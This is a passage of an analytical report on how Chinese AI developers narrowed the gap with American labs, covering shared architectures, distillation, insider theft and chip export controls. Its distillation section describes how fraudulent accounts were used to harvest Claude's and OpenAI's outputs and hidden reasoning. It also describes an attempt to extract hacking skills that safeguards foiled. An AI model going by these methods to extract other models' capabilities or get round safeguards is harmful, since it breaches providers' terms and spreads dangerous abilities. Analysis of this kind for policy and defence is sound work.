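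Moonshot's solution was to check the largest score S in each attention head after every step. If S exceeded a limit τ, set at 100, it shrank the weights that produce the queries and keys. In an ordinary attention layer, both sets are multiplied by

√(τ / S)

A score is the product of a query and a key, so multiplying both sets of weights by √(τ/S) multiplies the score by τ/S. If the largest score, S, is 400 and the limit, τ, is 100, halving both sets of weights brings the score back to 100. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error, and described the method in *Kimi K2* for others to use.

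Moonshot has kept borrowing from DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis, a research company, records that the configuration file of a later model, Kimi K2.7-Code, still refers to DeepSeek-V3 by name. Kimi K3 has a different design, but Moonshot added DeepSeek Sparse Attention to it in November 2026, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In 24 of the 93 layers of the updated model, K3.1 Pro, a small component called an indexer selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens for the model to attend to, instead of all of them. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is at most 1.6% of the total. The South Korean company SKT had already used DeepSeek's indexer in its own model, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

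### American developers that use Chinese work

Thinking Machines, the American start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company took Inkling's mixture-of-experts design from DeepSeek-V3, according to *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*, in the newsletter weijinresearch.

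Kimi's contribution to Inkling was limited. Thinking Machines did its own pretraining, on 45 trillion tokens. Raschka notes that the company used the open models' answers only to start post-training, then spent most of the post-training compute on reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues that American start-ups train their models on answers from Chinese ones because they have no legal access to better models at home. Moonshot's open weights gave Thinking Machines a lawful way to do this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their models' answers. Sequoia also cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The count shows how widely developers use Qwen, but it is weak evidence about frontier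 models, since most adaptations are small changes for a particular task.

Moonshot has benefited from recent American research in turn. According to Raschka, Kimi K3's experts use essentially the same compressed design as Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia.

### Whether openness helps the follower more

The leading American companies publish little about their best models but can read everything the Chinese companies publish. Whether this favours the American companies depends on how much of the Chinese work is new to them.

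In a simplified case, N followers each find f useful ideas that none of the others has found, and all of them publish. Each follower gains the ideas of the other N − 1, or (N − 1)f ideas. The leader had already found a share s of the published ideas, so it gains only (1 − s)Nf. The followers gain more than the leader if

s > 1/N

With five followers, the gap narrows only if the leader has already found more than a fifth of their ideas. If each follower finds 15 ideas and the leader already knows 80% of them, each follower gains 60 from the other four and the leader gains 15. If the leader knows none of them, it gains 75 and pulls further ahead.

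Amodei's judgement that DeepSeek-V3 was at best on trend suggests that the share is well above a fifth. He could not disclose Anthropic's methods to prove it. The true share may also vary widely between papers.

Open weights favour followers more clearly than published research does. A company that is behind can use a released model's outputs as training data or build on its weights, while a company that already has a stronger model has little use for it. But this helps American followers as much as Chinese ones.

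Sharing research and weights has not been enough to close the gap between open models and the best closed ones. In August 2024 the best closed model on Arena led the best open one, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by only seven points, enough to win 51% of votes against it. Stanford HAI found that by March 2026 the lead had grown to 49 points over the Chinese model GLM-5, enough to win 57% of votes. It attributes the wider gap to new closed models such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Open developers reproduced the basic method behind o1-preview within months, but closed developers kept improving their models.

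### What researchers carry with them

Papers usually leave out some of what their authors know, such as which experiments failed and which settings make a large training run unstable. A researcher who changes jobs takes this knowledge to the new employer.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, covers the careers of more than 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. Stanford University's Hoover Institution published it in 2025. Over half of the researchers had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of them had returned to China.

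DeepSeek therefore did not depend on a large group of people trained in the United States. The study can't rule out that a few researchers brought important methods from there, since one person may be enough to explain a method. But someone who studied at an American university would not normally have learned the secrets of a company such as OpenAI, and lists of past affiliations don't show what anyone learned at each place.

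Fewer researchers may follow this route in future. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of Stanford HAI's AI Index. That figure covers all nationalities, but if fewer Chinese researchers are moving too, fewer will take American experience home, while more will spend their whole careers at Chinese companies and universities. The number of Chinese papers among the 100 most-cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the number of American papers fell from 64 to 46.

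### Less disclosure and more closed models

Aschenbrenner was right that the leading American companies had stopped publishing their methods. Fudan University's summary lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose the size of their models or training data. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and only four were fully open source. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

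The figure of 80 models understates how much knowledge spread, because rivals can still learn a great deal from a model that counts as undisclosed on this measure. Moonshot didn't need DeepSeek's training code to reuse the design of V3, because the technical report and the downloadable model were enough.

A more direct threat to the exchange is that some Chinese developers now keep their best models closed. Alibaba already did this in part in 2024, when it released dense versions of Qwen2.5 but sold access to the mixture-of-experts versions only through its cloud service. AI Beat's *Open Weights at One Trillion* reports that Alibaba also kept Qwen3.6-Max closed in April 2026. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, also withheld the weights of some of its 2026 models.

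Some Chinese developers still release the weights of their advanced models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in November. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot had also published two of K3's main ideas as papers with code, and Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. The Chinese government could change this. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models but had not announced a final policy.

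### What less sharing would do to catch-up time

If companies stopped publishing, followers would have to rediscover more methods themselves. How much this slowed them would depend on whether they found those methods late or not at all.

If the compute required to match a given model falls tenfold a year, a follower with an eighth of the leader's compute catches up in about 11 months. If the follower could get only half of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, and never found the rest, the compute it needed would fall about 3.2-fold (√10) a year, and catching up would take nearly 22 months (log 8 / log √10 ≈ 1.8 years). If it instead found every missing method four months late, about as long as DeepSeek took to follow o1-preview, catching up would take about 13 months.

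Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' point that rivals eventually discover methods independently supports the shorter estimate. So does the variety of solutions to the same problem, since a company that can't copy one solution may find another that works about as well. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for instance, both improved the connections that carry information between a model's layers. DeepSeek widened them in V4, while Moonshot let each layer draw selectively on earlier ones. In Moonshot's experiments, its version matched a standard model while using 20% less training compute.

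DeepSeek and Moonshot could read each other's papers and the same earlier research, so their success doesn't show how quickly they would have found their solutions in isolation. Rediscovering a design also takes computing power. Moonshot ran many experiments on alternatives to DeepSeek-V3's design and found nothing better. Without DeepSeek's report, it would have needed to find that design as well, on chips it could otherwise have used to train K2.

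## Whether the catch-up involved copied outputs or stolen secrets

By 2026 several Chinese companies were training their models on answers from American ones, against the owners' terms of use and, by Anthropic's count, on a very large scale. There is much less evidence that they did this in 2024 and early 2025, when the gap narrowed most. No public evidence shows that any Chinese model was built from stolen weights, and the best-documented theft, from Google, involved data-centre technology.

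Estimates of how much distillation helped range from almost nothing to a several-fold reduction in training compute. Distillation probably saved Chinese developers some months in areas such as coding and agent work, but it could not replace the reinforcement learning that the best models now need.

### The accusations over DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 of training R1 on its models' outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the accusation as being that DeepSeek had extracted the reasoning that OpenAI hid from users. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial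 evidence" of distillation, but neither he nor OpenAI published it.

In the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek said that the web pages used to pretrain V3 included answers written by OpenAI models, but that it had not added them on purpose. It also pointed to its experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning works without o1's reasoning, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek trained R1 without it.

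R1-Zero is better evidence. DeepSeek says it gave this model no examples of reasoning, but the model scored within two percentage points of R1 on the AIME 2024 math exam. If that account is right, copied reasoning could have added only a little to R1's mathematical ability. Copied answers could have helped more with writing and everyday requests, where R1-Zero was weak.

Some analysts look for signs of copying by comparing which words and phrases each model uses unusually often. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on text from OpenAI's models to training on text from Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

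OpenAI repeated its charge in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and of using American models' outputs to train R1's successor, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect these outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately answer a request for comment, The News reported. The memo's published passages don't show what went into the R1 of January 2025.

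### Anthropic's first count and the White House memo

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude models to three Chinese developers, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought |
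|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and to senior staff at Moonshot. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start learning from a new model almost as soon as the leader sells access to it.

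Google reported similar attempts on Gemini the same month. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In a memo, he told agencies to share information with the companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. He accepted ordinary distillation as a legitimate technique. According to ASIS, he also warned that copied models could appear to match the originals on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

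Chinese critics see a double standard. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that Stanford and Berkeley researchers built the early chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna on text from OpenAI's models, and that the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. It adds that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The Cursor example is weak, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on. The other examples show that American developers have also trained on text without its owners' consent.

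### The charges against Kimi K3

About a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports the government's claim that Moonshot had built Fable's outputs into K3. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls cover, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot denied the distillation charge. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers objected that the government had offered no evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

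The dates also made the charge doubtful. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that the American government then put export controls on it, which in practice cut off everyone, and lifted them on 30 June. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after Fable's return. Customers had also had access for part of June, but even the full 37 days between the two releases would have been a short time to collect answers, filter them, train on them and then carry out the reinforcement learning that follows. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, concludes that Fable probably had no effect on K3.

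Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as Kimi's and kept at least some of them for training. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, the vast majority to Claude Opus rather than Fable. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu AI, which wanted the model's hacking skills but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results.

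Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot. Moonshot therefore probably trained on Claude's answers while it was finishing Kimi K3, but those answers seem to have come from Opus rather than Fable. It is unknown how much of this material was used to train K3. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to improve Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it names no Kimi model.

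At the end of September, OpenAI described another campaign. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators began extracting the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models in the first week of July, without breaking the company's encryption or entering a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. The campaign began too late to have contributed much to K3.

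The Decoder suggests that K3's poor results in hacking are a sign of distillation. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so a model that learned from Claude would have seen few examples of them. This is possible, but Chinese models had done badly at hacking in every earlier CAISI study, and a developer that neglected the subject would get the same result. Anthropic has also found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities, including in hacking, even when the copied answers contain little about them, so a model distilled from Claude would not necessarily be bad at hacking.

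Because of this forwarding, someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service in those weeks may occasionally have been scoring Claude's answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also forwarded requests from selected users of coding tools. Testers can avoid the problem by downloading the published weights and running the model themselves.

### How much text the developers collected

Lambert estimated how much text Anthropic's February figures represent. Moonshot and MiniMax together had 16.4 million exchanges, which would total about 150 to 400 billion tokens if each contained 10,000 to 25,000. He and his colleagues used about 20 billion tokens to teach their own open model, Olmo 3, to answer questions, and he considers a set ten times larger very reasonable. He judges that Moonshot and MiniMax had enough to improve their post-training noticeably, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would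 have made a negligible difference.

That judgement on DeepSeek no longer holds for 2026 as a whole. In September Anthropic counted 81 times as many exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days. The table applies Lambert's assumption about length to the September figures.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
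| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 230 to 580 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 120 to 300 billion |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4 to 10 billion |

Alibaba's total would be up to a tenth of the 36 trillion tokens it used to pretrain Qwen3. It also far exceeds the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic had reported to American lawmakers in June for the six weeks up to 5 June. Either Alibaba increased its use sharply after that or Anthropic later attributed more accounts to Alibaba.

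These token counts are probably far above the amount of useful training text. An agent on a long task often resends the earlier steps with each request, so the same text may appear many times. The developers also used many exchanges for other purposes. Alibaba had Claude help build its systems for developing models, and Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also could not have used anything from June or July for Qwen3.7-Max, which it released in May.

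### What a model gains from a stronger teacher

A developer can transfer a skill with far fewer than hundreds of billions of tokens. DeepSeek showed this when it openly trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, or about 4 billion tokens at about 5,000 tokens per example. Epoch AI compares the results.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
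|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

By the six-operations rule, training the 32-billion-parameter model on these examples once takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the AIME problems. When DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size with reinforcement learning instead, it solved only 47%. For a small model, copying a strong teacher, when one is available, works much better than reinforcement learning.

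The table also shows that every student did worse than R1 on every test, and that the gap grew as the models got smaller. The gap was wider on science questions, which call for broad knowledge, than on the easier mathematics test. The students were already competent models before they were trained on R1's outputs, and the figures leave out the much larger cost of Alibaba's pretraining.

Epoch AI infers from such comparisons how much compute a developer saves by training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). The pretraining saving appears to be more than a hundredfold on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA, so neither test alone is a good guide. Across many tests, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also made other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation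 can reduce the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it.

The earlier formula for catch-up time gives an idea of what this is worth. If distillation divides the compute a follower needs by d, then

years to catch up = log(R / d) / log g

A follower with an eighth of the leader's compute (R = 8) takes about 11 months to catch up without distillation if the compute needed falls tenfold a year (g = 10). Catching up takes about seven months if distillation halves the compute needed (d = 2), and about five if distillation cuts it to a third (d = 3), which is about six months less than without distillation.

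This estimate is more likely too high than too low. Some measurements of how fast compute needs fall already include the benefit of training on better models' text, so the formula may count that benefit twice. The formula also assumes distillation helps every skill equally. And the follower can't start copying a model until the leader sells access to it.

### Why copying cannot replace reinforcement learning

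In reinforcement learning, a model has to practise on its own answers. Claude's answers would show which of Claude's approaches worked, but they would not show another model's typical mistakes or let that model learn to avoid them. According to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, generating the practice answers takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and a developer can't get them from another company's model.

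Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same argument. He thinks Chinese developers mostly use distilled answers to give a model basic skills, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning. The harder work is building varied practice tasks, checking answers reliably and stopping the model from exploiting flaws in the checks. He cites R1-Zero as proof that developers can skip the distillation step, though training is then somewhat less efficient.

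Training without copied examples can be much less efficient. When GRPO uses groups of 16 answers, the model learns only from groups that contain a correct one. If some copied examples first raise the model's success rate from 1% to 15%, about six times as many groups do. Millidge's alternative is to have the model try each problem many times, keep the correct attempts and train on those. This uses more compute, which Chinese developers are short of.

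American models can also help with reinforcement learning without supplying the answers that the student learns from. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, that Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Alibaba used it to help build practice environments. These are the parts that Millidge calls hard, and they probably account for some of the time Chinese developers took to match o3. Lambert thinks the effect was small, noting that AI graders are unreliable and that he had seen only a small number of DeepSeek samples reported. Anthropic's September account describes much heavier use but does not measure how much this improved the models.

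### How much of Chinese progress depended on distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Chinese developers' successes don't prove export controls useless, because their rapid advances depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The company says its own experiments produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected, but this claim would be easier to judge if Anthropic had published the experiments in detail.

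Lambert does not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese models' abilities, and doubts that anyone could measure its effect on the time gap. He thinks it helps most when a developer enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics problems, because a first set of good answers saves the developer a lot of work. But the best model is often not the best one to distill from, and he expects the benefit to shrink as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training.

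Millidge believes that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese companies much. American developers pay experts to solve problems and write out their reasoning, and he argues that Chinese companies could hire their own experts but use American models because it is cheaper. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author had visited most of the leading Chinese developers, is less confident about the supply of experts. China has no equivalent of the American firms that sell such data, and one team said that local suppliers had delivered poor work. The author still expects a cut-off to cause only a temporary setback, because demand would create an industry to supply the data.

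Interconnected also argued that only independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot depended on distillation, since large technology groups have data from their other businesses. But by Anthropic's figures, Alibaba, one of the largest groups, had more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, though it may not have needed them.

All three parties have a stake in this. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls, Lambert builds open models, and Millidge says that Zyphra also prefers distilling from models to hiring people. It is hard to believe that copying on this scale was worthless, since the developers went to considerable trouble and expense to keep it going. But we can't tell from the number of exchanges how much worse the models would have been without them. The best available estimate takes Epoch's several-fold saving and reduces it for the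 growing share of reinforcement learning, which leaves a benefit of perhaps a few months.

The estimate is lower for the first part of the catch-up. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 before Anthropic reported any of these campaigns, and the methods in its papers explain most of what made the two models efficient and good at reasoning. By contrast, Alibaba and Moonshot released their 2026 models while both were collecting Claude's answers on a large scale.

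### Thefts from American AI companies

The best-documented case of theft involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began taking confidential files in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The thousands of pages he took described the chips, other hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models. In 2023 Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large models. Documents from the case showed plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform, according to Business Today (2026).

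A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that his actions would. He let the trade-secret counts stand but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

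Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) counts five sanctioned organisations in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Ding took files on how to build and run very large computing systems, which could help a company train many models. But he did not take a frontier model's weights, and none of these accounts connects his files to DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. The case shows that one employee could remove a lot of valuable material, but it does not show that the material helped anyone catch up.

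A break-in at OpenAI in early 2023 came closer to the methods Aschenbrenner wanted to protect. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff and board about the break-in, but not the public or the police. It believed the intruder was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner, who still worked there, wrote to the board afterwards that the company was doing too little to keep China from stealing its secrets.

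Companies have also accused departing employees of taking secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, claiming that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI a month later. These are allegations, and they involve American companies, but they are still relevant because methods that employees can take to an American rival can also reach Chinese companies.

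Some model weights have also leaked. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA models online after the company had given them to selected researchers. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its older models. Neither leak included the best model of its day, and Meta soon made its next generation openly available anyway.

### What the lack of evidence is worth

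The absence of evidence for theft means more when a theft would probably have come to light. Let p be the probability of a theft before anyone looks for signs of it, and d the probability that the public would have learned of it. If nothing has come out, the probability falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

A lack of public evidence would lower a 20% suspicion of theft to about 2% if the public had a 90% chance of learning about the theft, but only to about 18% if that chance was 10%. The starting figures are invented, but the difference matters because the chances of the public learning about stolen weights and about stolen methods are near opposite ends of that range.

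A company that published a stolen model would run a large risk of being caught. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V3, R1 or Kimi K3, and an American developer could compare them with its own. Further training changes a model's weights only slightly, so a copy would still strongly resemble the original unless the thief worked to disguise it. American developers have strong reasons to check for a match and announce one. It is therefore very unlikely that any of the leading open-weight Chinese models is a modified copy of an American one.

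This check doesn't cover closed Chinese models, such as some of Alibaba's best. It would also miss a company that kept a stolen model on its own servers and trained a new model on its outputs, because the new model's weights would not resemble the stolen one's. The company would learn more this way than from purchased answers, since it could see every hidden step of reasoning and the probability of each possible next token.

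The lack of evidence that methods were stolen is only weak evidence that none were. An idea passed on in conversation leaves no file to compare, and two companies may easily arrive at similar designs. Victims may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. The public learned of the OpenAI break-in from a newspaper more than a year after it happened, and prosecutors charged Ding nearly two years after they say he began stealing. The detail in DeepSeek's published reports is better evidence that it worked independently, but the reports can't rule out outside help with the parts they cover less fully, especially the training data.

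### Which protection fits which case

| Case | What the follower obtained | Type | Protection that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main methods of DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero | Published research and its own results | Independent work, as far as anyone has shown | None |
| Kimi K2's use of DeepSeek-V3's design | A published design | Permitted use | Not publishing |
| The campaigns against Claude and OpenAI's models | Answers and some hidden reasoning | Breach of terms | Checks on customers, concealed reasoning, limits on access, legal penalties |
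| Ding's files | Documents on computing systems | Theft by an insider | Limits on what each employee can see and copy |
| The 2023 break-in at OpenAI | Employees' discussions of methods | Theft by an outsider | Secure internal communications |
| A copy of a frontier model's weights | No known Chinese case | Theft | RAND's highest security levels |

Whether copying a model's outputs is theft or only a breach of terms is partly a legal question, and no court has settled it. Just Security says it is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. It considers a charge of unauthorised access more promising, because the distillers used false identities. Anthropic says that some accounts also relied on stolen payment cards and passwords, so the people who set them up may have committed theft even if the model's owner lost only answers. The length of a lead, though, depends on what the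 follower received. Answers let it approach the abilities of a model already on sale, while a stolen method or an unreleased model could help it go further.

RAND's strictest measures for protecting model weights would not stop distillation, because copiers can collect a model's answers through the same service that paying customers use. A developer can make copying slower and more expensive. Anthropic now shows summaries in place of Claude's full reasoning and asks customers whose activity looks suspicious to prove their identity. Its safeguards on Fable worked against Zhipu, but Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model. One company's precautions therefore do little unless its competitors take similar ones.

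Just Security calls for the government to impose sanctions in stages, starting with a trade blacklist, because technical defences do not penalise distillers. Uren doubts that Washington will go far with sanctions. In June 2026 the administration held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. He thinks the temporary controls on Fable probably prevented distillation, but only because they blocked everyone else from using the model too.

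## How far chips explain the remaining gap

The leading American developers have about ten times as much computing power as many of their Chinese rivals, and that difference is large enough to explain the whole remaining gap. At recent rates of progress, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power should trail by about seven to 11 months. If copying and shared ideas cut the computing it needs by two-thirds, it should trail by about four to six months. The measured lag is roughly five to eight months.

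Computing power alone doesn't produce good models, however. Meta used 11 times as much computing power on its largest Llama 3.1 model as DeepSeek used on V3, but DeepSeek overtook Meta within five months. A shortage of chips and a shortage of good methods also lengthen the lag in the same way, so the arithmetic doesn't separate their effects.

### American chip controls since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can use to build and run frontier models. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, responded to several of the rules by making new chips just below the limits.

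| Date | American decision | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 | The A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips |
| Late 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800 | The H20, with much less computing power but fast memory |
| January 2025 | Announced worldwide licensing and limits on cloud access (the AI Diffusion Rule) | Chips rented abroad, because the next administration dropped the rule in May |
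| Spring 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Weaker chips and existing stocks |
| August 2025 | Approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | The H20 again |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment | The H200, if Nvidia obtained licences |
| November 2026 | Required licences for data centres abroad that provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies | Smaller amounts of rented computing |

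The entries up to August 2025 follow the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and the H200 announcement appears in its *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Chinese government also limited supply. After Washington approved the H20, Beijing raised security concerns about it and in effect blacklisted another Nvidia chip.

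The gap between the two countries narrowed while these controls were in force. In late 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). The narrowing is weak evidence that chips matter little, because the first controls barely restricted training. The H800 had the same computing power as the H100 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek Debates*), and DeepSeek found ways around the H800's slower connections when it trained V3. Chinese companies could buy the H800 for about a year, and the chips remained useful long after sales stopped.

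### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before these controls existed. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the two companies also had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's next generation, Hopper, the same number Amodei cited. These included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which would leave about 30,000 H20s. They put the cost of all the servers at about $1.6 billion.

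Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise's *DeepSeek* suggests that he confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H20. An H20 does only about 15% as many operations a second as an H100. With 30,000 H20s among them, the 50,000 Hopper chips would have been worth about 24,500 H100s for training (20,000 + 0.15 × 30,000).

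Even so, by an outside estimate, DeepSeek had about 12 times the computing power of the 2,048 chips it used to train V3. It shared its chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading, and it also needed them for experiments and answering users' requests. On that estimate, DeepSeek was a substantial buyer of chips but still much smaller than the leading American companies.

Chinese developers have since had visible trouble serving customers. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within four days of launching Kimi K3 because it lacked computing power, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). DeepSeek reportedly cut off long conversations and set daily limits for non-paying users in November 2026, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026). These shortages don't prove that either company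 lacked chips for training, but a chip can't be used to train a new model while it is serving customers.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in another country. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that the firm Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. In November 2026 the American government moved to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as intended to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls.

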